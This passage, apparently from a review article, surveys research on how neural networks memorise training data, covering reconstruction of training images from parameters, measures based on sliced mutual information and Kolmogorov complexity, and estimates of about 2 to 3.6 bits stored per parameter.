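Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guarantees that the equation has only one solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the equation can have infinitely many solutions for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two margin examples have the same label and activate the same units, a weighted average can replace them. Two examples on opposite sides of a margin example can also replace it, if both have its label and activate the same units as it does.

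The two halves can lie arbitrarily far apart if the training examples leave some direction of the input space unused. Five hundred CIFAR10 photographs always leave such a direction, because they span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions. At the limit, the first-layer weights are sums of training inputs, so moving an input in an unused direction does not change the hidden units' outputs. Adding a large vector in that direction to one copy of a photograph and subtracting it from the other therefore leaves the equation satisfied.

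Such copies would soon have impossible pixel values, so an attacker who knows the valid range can rule many of them out. To test how much this knowledge matters, Refael and colleagues shifted every pixel value in the CIFAR10 training images by an amount the attacker did not know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely. In another test, with 500 random points on a sphere, searches from different starting distances satisfied the equation about equally well but ended at very different distances from the real data.

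Their theorems also imply that longer training allows alternative training sets that are further from the real one, whereas Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training. The two findings are compatible because Haim and colleagues searched with the right pixel range. Hiding that range is not a proven defence either, since an attacker might infer it from the parameters.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, found conditions under which the solution is unique. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose units raise a weighted sum of the inputs to a fixed power. With power 1, the equation determines only a weighted sum of the examples, and with power 2 only a weighted sum of products of pairs of input values. With power 3 or more, it can determine every margin example if the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and the network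 is wide enough. For images with 3,072 input values, the width condition at power 3 requires at least 4.7 million hidden units.

ReLU networks fall between these cases. Such a network is linear across inputs that activate the same units, so those examples can merge and split. Inputs that activate different units affect the parameters differently, so more units give more ways to tell inputs apart. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that reconstructions of 100 data points improved as the network became wider. It also proposes a search that exploits low-dimensional structure in the data, so the structure that allows false solutions can also help an attacker who knows about it.

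What a network keeps also depends on the training algorithm. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches, with two popular alternatives, Adam and Muon. Each tends towards a maximum margin, but under a different measure of parameter size. For Adam, in the version the theory covers, this measure is the largest absolute value of any parameter. The optimiser-dependent part of the limiting condition then shows only which parameters reach that maximum and their signs, which is too little information to determine the training examples.

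In the main experiments, with 500 images, the reconstructions were best for Muon, coarser for SGD and mostly unrecognisable for Adam. Habani and colleagues attribute Muon's lead partly to how quickly it approaches its limit. SGD matched Muon with small training sets and matched or exceeded it in some architectures. The result for Adam shows resistance to these attacks but does not guarantee privacy, because a network trained with Adam could still hold just as much information about its data in a form that this equation does not reveal.

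### Data geometry and stable training

Margin theory applies to separable classes and a loss that pushes the parameters to infinity. With a squared loss on numerical labels, training can settle at finite parameters, and the stability of gradient descent limits what it can fit. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηc|. If c is greater than 2/η, the distance grows and gradient descent cannot stay there.

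In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) studied which data a network can memorise under this restriction. They assume a ReLU network with one hidden layer, squared loss, and parameters at which the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η in every direction. They do not assume that training has reached a minimum.

If the inputs lie on a sphere, a flat cut can slice off a small cap around any one of them that contains no other input. A ReLU that is active only on this cap can fit the label of that example without affecting the rest. Liang and colleagues prove that a network of at most n such units can fit any labels on n distinct inputs on a unit sphere, with a curvature of at most

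1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D is the largest absolute value of a label. With 1,000 inputs and labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003, so the solution is stable for any learning rate up to about 1.99. The inputs can be arbitrarily close together. What matters is that none lies between the others, which is a different condition from a large separation δ.

A point deep inside a cloud of data is harder to isolate, because every cut through it leaves many examples on each side. A ReLU that bends the function there is active on many examples, and large weights on such a unit raise the curvature of the loss. Points are also harder to isolate when the data share low-dimensional structure. If the data lie along a few lines in a 50-dimensional space, a cut crosses each line at most once, and the unit is active on everything to one side of the crossing. The other 49 dimensions don't help separate points on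 the same line.

For data spread evenly over a mixture of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap of every stable network shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples. The exponent doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, though the constants may. The guarantee is weak in practice, because even for lines, where m is 1, halving the main term of the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

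Liang and colleagues trained networks on noisy labels in 50 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1, and measured the squared error against the labels without noise. The error was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere, which means the networks had fitted almost all the noise, and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Most units were active on less than 10% of the examples on the sphere, while many were active on 10–40% of those on the lines.

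Real images only roughly follow low-dimensional structures. In a test with 30,000 inputs, a network quickly fitted the noise on random Gaussian inputs but resisted fitting it on MNIST digits for tens of thousands of steps. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that networks start to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. But the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and depends on units having adjustable thresholds. Without thresholds, even data spread uniformly over a sphere become harder to memorise.

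### Why mutual information ignores the margin

The mutual information between an input and its label does not reflect any of this geometry. Suppose two labels are equally common and the two classes do not overlap. The label has an entropy of one bit, and the input determines the label, so the mutual information is exactly one bit whether the gap between the classes is wide or tiny. Mutual information depends only on which inputs go with which labels, and stretching or bending the space does not change that.

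Sliced mutual information, which Goldfeld and Greenewald introduced in 2021, does depend on distances. To calculate it for a list of features X and a label Y, one picks a random direction, records only each example's position along it, and computes the mutual information between position and label. The measure is the average over all directions u:

SI(X; Y) = average over u of I(u·X; Y)

The wider the gap between two classes, the more directions they can be projected onto without overlapping. If the classes fill discs of radius 1 with a gap of 0.1 between them, about 20% of directions keep them fully apart, so the sliced mutual information is at least 0.20 bits. With a gap of 2, about two thirds of directions keep them apart, and the bound rises to 0.67 bits. For balls in ten dimensions with the same gap of 2, the bound is only 0.12 bits, because most directions in a high-dimensional space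 are nearly at right angles to the line between the centres.

These figures follow from a bound by Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured sliced mutual information between the features in each layer of a network and the training labels. This differs from the information that parameters hold about the data, and it moves in the opposite direction. When they replaced 20% or 40% of the labels with random ones, the measure fell in every hidden layer, although the network was storing more labels. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, it first rose as the network learned general patterns, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, and it fell more in the deeper layers. Wongso and colleagues attribute the fall to smaller margins and to features that spread over more dimensions.

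That explanation is plausible but not the only one. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Curse of Slicing* that copying one feature over all the others can raise sliced mutual information, even though it destroys information. In their examples, which project both variables, sliced mutual information also levels off early as the variables become more dependent, and shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions increases. A change during training could therefore mean that features have become more or less redundant, and values from layers of different widths can't be safely compared.

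### Predicting which examples a classifier will memorise

Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, applied a version of the measure to single examples. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set, here multiple-choice questions. For one example with features x and label y, the pointwise score is the average over directions u of

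log [ p(u·x, y) / (p(u·x) p(y)) ]

A low score means that the label is surprising given the features, as it would be for an outlier or a mislabelled example. Dentan and colleagues paused training when the median loss had fallen by 95%, before the model had memorised these examples. They predicted that it would later memorise the examples with scores of zero or less.

The predictions were checked against a membership inference test based on 100 additional models. An example counted as memorised if the test rated it at least 55 times more likely to be in the training set than not. Across five combinations of three datasets and three models with about seven billion parameters each, the method flagged 65.8% of the memorised examples and 23.3% of the others. It required the equivalent of about two-thirds of one pass through the data, while the full membership inference test required 100 passes.

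Most flagged examples are false alarms, because memorised ones are rare. Memorised examples made up 2.8% of the data in one combination, and at the average rates only about one flagged example in 13 would be memorised. Geometry also adds little to the ranking. On the combination that Dentan and colleagues report in most detail, the sliced measure ranked a random memorised example as more at risk than a random other example 77.6% of the time, and the ordinary training loss did so 77.2% of the time. The sliced measure is more practical because its threshold of zero worked without tuning, whereas a threshold for the loss has to be found for each task.

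## Counting the bits one trained model stores

To count the bits stored in one trained model, Morris and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure of information that applies to single objects. They did this because ranking examples by how likely a model is to memorise them does not give a number of bits. Excess memorisation does, but it is an average over possible training sets rather than a property of one model.

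### The shortest description of one text

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. The definition involves no probabilities. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million digits from coin flips almost always have a complexity of nearly a million, because no program can do much better than list them. Entropy can't distinguish these two strings, because it is a property of the coin, and a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

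The conditional version, K(x | θ), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also read θ, such as a language model's parameters. If the parameters contain x, a very short program may be enough.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but any working compression scheme gives an upper limit. For a language model, arithmetic coding gives

K(x | θ) ≤ −log₂ p(x | θ) + c

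where c is the size of the decoding program, which is the same for every text. The first term is the code length. It can be far above the true complexity. A language model may need about 3.3 bits for each digit in a long stretch of π, for example, although a short program can calculate them all.

### Unintended memorisation

Let θ be the trained model and r a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. Morris and colleagues define the unintended memorisation of a text x as

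K(x | r) − K(x | r, θ)

This is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the description of x for someone who already has the reference model. It corresponds to excess memorisation, with r in place of the distribution P. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples from a known distribution, the average of this quantity differs from the entropy version by at most a constant that does not depend on the size of the model or the data set.

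To estimate it, they replace each complexity with a code length. Someone who has both models can encode the text with whichever gives the shorter code, so the estimate is

L(x | r) − min(L(x | r), L(x | θ))

where L is the code length. Suppose the reference model needs 30 bits to encode "Ann's PIN is 4821", about 13 of them for the four random digits. If the trained model needs only 18 bits, the unintended memorisation is 12 bits. If the trained model needs 35 bits, it is zero, because the reference model's code is shorter.

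The estimate can err in either direction because it is the difference between two upper limits. It can also miss details that a model has stored in full. If the trained model encodes a PIN in 13 fewer bits than the reference model but uses 15 more bits for the surrounding words, the estimate is zero. A code that switched between the models partway through the text would reveal the stored PIN.

Morris and colleagues add up their estimates for single examples to get a total for the data set. They prove that, for independent examples and the entropy version of the measure, the amounts stored about each example add up to at most what the model stores about the whole data set. The sum can be smaller. For example, a model that recorded only whether two coin flips matched would store one bit about the pair but nothing about either flip alone.

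### Filling a model with random sequences

Random data solves the problem of choosing a reference model. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, and the best possible reference gives every token the same probability. If a trained model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored something about that sequence.

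The transformers had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues trained each model from scratch for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, and repeated every combination of model size and data set size with five random seeds.

On small data sets, the models stored nearly everything, so the total grew by about 704 bits with each added sequence. On larger data sets, the total levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues take this plateau as the model's capacity and estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

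A model with a million parameters can therefore store about 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 sequences. If it trained on 51,000 sequences, it would still store about 3.6 million bits, an average of 70 per sequence. When Morris and colleagues varied the length of the sequences or the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of sequences, the same figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter predicted total memorisation to within about 2% on average.

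Storing the parameters more precisely increased capacity only slightly. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, a 9% increase. Gradient descent therefore used less than a quarter of the bits available in each 16-bit parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained a similar figure independently. They took a transformer with 2.2 million parameters, already trained on Wikipedia articles, and trained all its parameters on random sequences of the same kind. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They also scored 1,024 random sequences that the model had not trained on, and found less than a quarter of a bit for each, which confirms that the measure detects stored sequences rather than some general skill.

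Measured capacity is a lower bound, since those readings rose steadily with training and the last doubling of training time still added a few per cent. Morris and colleagues say the same of their own figure, because gradient descent may not find the parameters that would store the most. They also train for a fixed number of steps, so each sequence occurs less often in a larger data set. Over a whole run, each sequence occurs about 400,000 times in a set of 5,100 and about 256 times in a set of eight million. With their largest data sets, the total stored was still below the plateau when training stopped.

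### Real text and double descent

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, cut into sequences of 64 tokens with all duplicates removed. They used a larger model trained on the full range of the data as the reference. When a training set was small, unintended memorisation rose with each text they added, because the model could encode its training texts better than the reference could. Unintended memorisation fell once the data set contained more bits than the model could store, because the model's predictions then relied more on general patterns, and the larger reference model captured these better.

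Some of this fall may come from how the estimate works. A model that has seen more text may still hold a name or number from one document, but the estimate counts it only if the model does better than the reference on the whole sequence. The fall therefore shows that the models depended less on individual texts, but it doesn't show that they had lost every detail.

The same experiment produced double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the data set grows. The rise usually comes near the point where the model can only just fit its training data. Morris and colleagues located this point in bits by calculating the size of the data set from the reference model's code length and the model's capacity from its number of parameters. The loss on new text rose as the size of the data set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly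 once it exceeded that capacity.

They suggest that a model with enough room stores its training texts separately. When it runs out of room, it has to use the same parameters for many texts, which favours patterns the texts share. These patterns also help with new text. The timing fits this explanation. But double descent also occurs when researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. The error then falls a second time in models with more room than they need, so a shortage of room can't be the cause.

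Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that models can also generalise early when they have more than enough capacity to memorise their training data. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task on which models often grok, meaning that they fit the training examples long before they do well on new ones. Some models with well over the capacity needed to memorise the training set did well on new examples as soon as they fitted it. This suggests that lack of capacity isn't the only thing that stops a model from memorising first. If it were, grokking should begin as soon as capacity exceeds the size of the data set.

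Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same models on random labels. The number of passes needed to reach 99% accuracy depended mainly on f, the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

This gives about 37 passes when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Memorising is so slow in the second case that a model the labels would only half fill may find the rule first. Across ten primes, the model size at which memorising became faster than finding the rule closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. The relative speed of the two processes might also contribute to the result on web text, but Song and Ye tested only arithmetic.

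Morris and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full. They dropped the word from the abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *How much can language models memorize?* This makes sense, because grokking usually refers to a delay during one training run, while their experiment compares data sets of different sizes. The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is unchanged.

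### How much the reference model decides

For real text, the result depends on the reference model. A weak reference makes memorisation look too high, because anything the trained model has learned about English that the reference hasn't will count as memorised. A reference that has memorised the text makes it look too low. If both models can reproduce a famous poem, the reference needs almost no bits to encode it, so the trained model's measured unintended memorisation is close to zero. The measure therefore works best for texts that the reference model can't have been trained on. For widely copied texts, a low score may mean only that many models have stored them.

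Tan and colleagues handled this problem differently when they measured how much ordinary fine-tuning stores. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. For each training answer, they counted the bits that the adapter saved compared with the original model. They then subtracted the saving on similar answers that the adapter had not trained on, to remove what it had learned about the task in general. They also trained control adapters on a third set of answers to correct for any difference in difficulty between the first two.

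The task was adding three-digit numbers, and the original model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples when trained with supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers. It stored about 57 bits when trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own correct answers, and reached about the same accuracy. The adapter has 2.2 million parameters, so it could hold 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, and both methods used a negligible part of that capacity.

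The exact reference is known for random secrets, as it is for random sequences. Tan and colleagues added random secrets to another training set as answers to prompts that contained no information about them. Training made three passes over the data, so a secret that appeared once in the set occurred three times during training. The table shows the average number of bits per secret that the adapter stored under supervised fine-tuning.

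| Secret | Appearances in the training set | Bits in the secret | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 4 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Eight digits | 1 | 26.4 | 4.5 |
| Eight digits | 4 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 26.4 | 23.8 |

The model stored no bits of any secret when trained with GRPO. It almost never guessed a secret correctly, so it almost never received a reward for one. In the addition task, it often gave the right answer by itself, and rewards for those answers let it store some of them.

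### Two bits per parameter for facts

In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage of facts instead of exact sequences. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. The wording and order of the sentences varied at random, so a model could not do well by memorising one fixed text per person.

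The number of bits in such a data set follows from the way it was generated. If each of N people has K attributes and each attribute has D equally likely values, the values carry

N × K × log₂ D bits

The full count also includes the names and the lists of possible values. With a million people, six attributes and 300 values per attribute, the formula gives about 49 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li then used a trained model's performance to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits it has stored, which is the fewest it must contain to perform that well.

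When each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth and width. With 100 occurrences, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The number of occurrences is different from the number of passes through the data, because a single pass through a large collection of web pages could include the capital of the United States many thousands of times.

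Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of trained models. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. These results and the small gain that Morris and colleagues found from 32-bit numbers suggest that the finer digits of each parameter store very little.

Other training data can take up much of a model's capacity, so capacity alone does not determine how much the model stores from any one part of the data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk, even though each useful fact occurred 100 times in both cases. When each fact occurred 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the models could then learn which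 texts were worth storing.

### Why the estimates differ

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports how wide a one-layer transformer had to be to learn every fact in a set of random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). Width is the length of the vector that represents each token. From 45 facts to 49,920, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the paper describes capacity as growing exponentially with width. This seems at first to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter.

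However, each person, place or thing in these data sets has its own token, and the model has a vector for each token. The narrowest model that succeeded on 49,920 facts had a width of 19, with 4,617 parameters outside the table of token vectors and about 316,000 inside it. The facts carry about 700,000 bits, more than the 4,617 parameters could hold even at 32 bits each, so most of the information must be in the table. Dividing the bits by the total number of parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the six largest data sets all give between 2.04 and 2.19. The exponential growth in width is therefore compatible with the estimate of about 2 bits per parameter.

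The same experiments show that the training recipe can strongly affect how capacity appears to grow. When the experimenters tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Tuning weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well made that number grow far more slowly. The models used regularities in the data, such as relations that hold in both directions, to fit the same number of facts with a smaller width only when all four settings were tuned.

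Song and Ye's estimate is the lowest, at 0.785 bits per parameter. To measure the capacity of their own models, they trained them on random labels, each paired with an input of four random tokens.

| Study | What the model had to store | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | A million steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random sequences | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
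| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the same model | Random sequences | 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied wording | 1,000 occurrences | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied wording | 100 occurrences | 1 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random facts, all correct | Up to 40,000 passes | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 passes | 0.785 |

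Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. In a random sequence, every token adds to the total, including the early tokens that identify the sequence. Song and Ye count only the label, although the model also needs some information to tell the inputs apart. The counts for random facts likewise include only the last item of each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the sentence patterns, which the count of facts leaves out.

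Training also affects how much a model stores. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both make exact storage harder. Their models were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. These choices suited their purpose of comparing memorisation and generalisation under the same conditions, but they make 0.785 a poor guide to how much transformers in general can store.

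Longer training alone would probably not raise the figure for facts to 3.6 bits per parameter. The models that learned random facts had up to 40,000 passes and still stored only about 2.2. Requiring every fact to be correct may explain some of the gap, because a model can hold more bits in total when it has too much to learn. One of Tan and colleagues' adapters, on a version of Qwen2.5, stored 93% of 1,600 random sequences, or 1.91 bits per parameter. With 3,200 sequences it stored only 54%, but this came to 2.22 bits per parameter.

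A measurement can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the number of parameters. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%, so even a perfectly stored token took more than 5 of its 11 bits to encode. After they added one trainable number that scaled the output, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

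How much a parameter stores also depends on where it is in the model. Adapters on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on attention layers stored 2.03. This fits Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, in which the feed-forward layers hold the labels. A single figure for bits per parameter is thus a rough average over parts of a model that store different amounts.

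### From small models to large ones

Almost all these estimates come from models far smaller than those in everyday use. Tan and colleagues' largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained only a small adapter on it. The estimate, 2.00 bits per parameter, was still rising when training stopped. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters but measured capacity on the small ones, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other data, architectures or training methods.

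If 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with seven billion parameters, the model could store about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. If it trained on a trillion tokens, and a good reference model needed 3 bits to encode each one, the training set would carry about 120 times as much information as the model could hold. On average, the model could keep at most 0.025 bits per token, or 1.6 bits for each sequence of 64 tokens.

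This average does not rule out that the model memorised a particular text. The same 25 billion bits would be enough to store about eight billion tokens exactly, and a text that occurs many times could take up much more than an equal share. Morris and colleagues also found that the texts their models memorised most tended to contain rare tokens.

A model with a large capacity will not necessarily fill it with its training texts. The capacity experiments repeat each example hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a language model may be trained on an ordinary document only once or a few times. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure had already fallen by half at 100 occurrences, and Tan and colleagues' adapter stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret that occurred three times. For rare documents, the number of occurrences may limit storage long before capacity does.

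### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If storing facts takes parameters, the facts a model knows are evidence of its size. Many companies do not disclose their models' parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate a model's parameter count from its answers alone, using 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that a model can't easily work out, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. If the plausible range covers about 500 years, the answer carries about 9 bits.

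Li calibrated the test on 93 models with known sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li also estimated each model's size using a calibration on the other 92. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

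Some models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters in these models predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. We would expect this if facts take up storage, since an expert can hold facts even when it is not in use. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although they used 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

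Newer models did not score noticeably higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li takes this as evidence that better methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

The test measures capacity only indirectly. At 9 bits each, 1,400 answers carry about 12,600 bits, and even the smallest of the 93 models could store many times that amount. The test relies on the tendency of larger models to answer questions about rarer facts correctly, which also depends on their training data. It would overestimate the size of a small model trained heavily on obscure institutions. It underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer, so Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

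The choice of questions also favours the result somewhat, because Li dropped questions that a more capable model in a comparison group got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it makes accuracy follow size more closely than it would on an unfiltered set.

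## Which tokens identify a continuation

The number of bits a model has stored about a text doesn't show what a prompt must contain for the model to produce that text. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so whatever it stores about a continuation is attached to some part of the context. How fast the model memorises the continuation may therefore depend on how well that part of the context distinguishes the text from other training texts.

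"Separable" tokens can mean tokens whose vectors lie far apart, as in Kajitsuka and Sato's condition of token-wise separatedness. Any collection of texts can meet that condition, so it can't explain why a model memorises one collection faster than another. Two other properties might explain it. One is how distinct the contexts are, which depends on how many training texts have the same tokens in the same places. The other is how easy it is to find the token that makes a context distinct. If every entry in a register has a unique number, the number is easier to find when it always comes first than when it can appear anywhere in the entry, though the entries are equally distinct in both cases.

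### Conditioning sets

Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, describes a context by the tokens that settle what comes next. Let xₜ be the token at position t, and let Cₜ be a selection of the tokens before it. The selection is sufficient if

H(xₜ | Cₜ) = 0

that is, if the tokens in Cₜ leave no uncertainty about xₜ. The smallest sufficient selection is the conditioning set. The entropy covers only the training texts, so the next token has to be certain within the training data but not in the language as a whole.

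Suppose a training set consists of three sentences:

- Ann moved to Leeds and became a nurse.
- Bob moved to Leeds and became a baker.
- Ann moved to York and became a judge.

The name "Ann" alone leaves two possible jobs, as does the town "Leeds". The name and town together determine the job in every sentence, so they form the conditioning set for the last word. In some sentences, a single word is enough. For example, "York" is an identifying token because it occurs only in the sentence that ends with "judge". It would no longer be one if a fourth sentence described a dentist in York.

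If no two training texts begin the same way, the whole preceding text is always enough to identify the continuation. A model can then, in principle, memorise every continuation, but this doesn't explain why it memorises some faster than others. Álvarez Lucendo hypothesises that the speed depends on how simple the conditioning set is.

The number of tokens needed to identify a random sequence depends on the size of the vocabulary. In a set of 1,000 random sequences with 10 possible tokens, about 100 other sequences have the same token as a given sequence at a given position. About 10 of those also match at a second position, and it takes four or five tokens to make another match unlikely. With 50,000 possible tokens, the expected number of other sequences with the same token at a given position is 0.02, so one token identifies about 98% of the sequences. Most tokens in random sequences from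 a large vocabulary can therefore identify their sequence, even though these sequences have no pattern and carry many more bits than sequences of the same length from a small vocabulary.

### Memorising a random string

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained language models repeatedly on a single random string, usually 1,024 letters long. Each string used an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters, and each letter was one token. The models had 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and in the main experiments they had already been trained on ordinary text.

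Training went through two phases. In the guessing phase, accuracy rose to the level of random guessing (50% for two letters, about 4% for 26) and stayed there for a while. A Pythia model with a billion parameters reached this level after about eight passes over the string. By then it assigned almost all its probability to letters in the alphabet but spread it evenly among them. In the memorisation phase, accuracy rose towards 100%. Llama 2 models skipped the guessing phase because they could infer the alphabet from about 100 tokens of context, without training on the string. They did go through it when the alphabet consisted of tokens chosen at random from their whole vocabulary.

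The models memorised higher-entropy strings faster. A string of 1,024 random letters carries about 4,800 bits if it uses 26 letters and 1,024 bits if it uses two. Yet the models memorised the strings with 13 and 26 letters first, and some models had still not memorised those with two and four letters after 100 passes. To test whether entropy or the number of letters was responsible, Speicher and colleagues made strings that used all 26 letters but contained so many a's that their entropy matched that of strings from a smaller alphabet. The models memorised these slowly too, so entropy was responsible.

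This may be because fewer preceding letters are needed to identify a place in a high-entropy string. In a string drawn from an alphabet of 26 letters, any given place shares its preceding letter with about 39 other places on average, its preceding two letters with 1.5, and its preceding three with 0.06. With an alphabet of two letters, the preceding 14 letters must match to bring the number down to 0.06. Speicher and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a prefix of a given length is a better guide to the next token when entropy is high.

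One of Speicher and colleagues' own experiments counts against a simple version of this idea. They gave each letter a favoured successor, up to 64 times as likely to follow it as any other letter, while keeping all letters equally common overall. Accuracy in the guessing phase rose because the previous letter was now a useful guide, but the models took about as long as before to memorise the whole string. They conclude that more predictive short prefixes don't by themselves make a string easier to memorise. However, favoured successors also make different parts of a string more alike. With 26 letters and the strongest preference, each new letter adds about 2.2 bits of information instead of 4.7, so it takes about twice as many letters to identify a position in the string. Because the strings became more predictable and their parts less distinct at the same time, the experiment can't separate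 the two effects.

Speicher and colleagues also argue that their results rule out the idea that models store strings by compressing them, because the more compressible strings took longer to learn. That conclusion seems too strong. They measured how fast accuracy rose, not how many bits a finished model uses to store a string, and a string that is slow to learn can still need few bits.

### Short prefixes and the rest of the string

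To test how much context a model needs to recall a token, Speicher and colleagues kept the last few tokens before each position and replaced everything earlier with new random letters from the same alphabet. After 30 passes over a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, the billion-parameter Pythia model recalled nearly every token from prefixes of less than 5–10% of the string's length. Short prefixes worked less well with smaller alphabets, as expected, since a short prefix then matches more places in the string. With more training, shorter prefixes were enough.

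Recall depended on the distribution of the earlier tokens but hardly at all on their exact identity. It got worse when the experimenters replaced all of these tokens with a single repeated letter, and much worse when they deleted them. Halving or doubling the number of tokens made no difference. So recall required a short exact cue and some indication of which letters were likely.

GPT-2 and OPT, which give every position in the context its own code, relied much more on a token's position in the string. Short prefixes were not enough for models with no earlier training. Speicher and colleagues suggest that models acquire a preference for recent tokens when they train on ordinary text. So even when a short prefix is enough to identify the continuation in the data, a particular model may use a different cue.

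The models seem to learn a random string as many separate associations, not as a list that has to be learned in order from the beginning. In pretrained models, a token's position had little to do with when they memorised it. Cutting the string into as many as 64 pieces and training on all of them together hardly changed the speed of memorisation either. The same two phases appeared when Speicher and colleagues embedded random strings in Wikipedia text, although memorisation was slower.

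Models also memorised new strings faster after memorising others. Speicher and colleagues trained the Pythia model on 16 strings of 26 letters, one after another, for 50 passes each. The model took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy on a string when it had memorised no others, but only 8 after it had memorised 15. The gain came in the memorisation phase, so it wasn't just due to already knowing the alphabet. Accuracy on earlier strings fell as training continued, though more slowly for strings later in the series. Speicher and colleagues do not explain why memorising earlier strings helps with new ones.

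### Identifiers and rare words in real text

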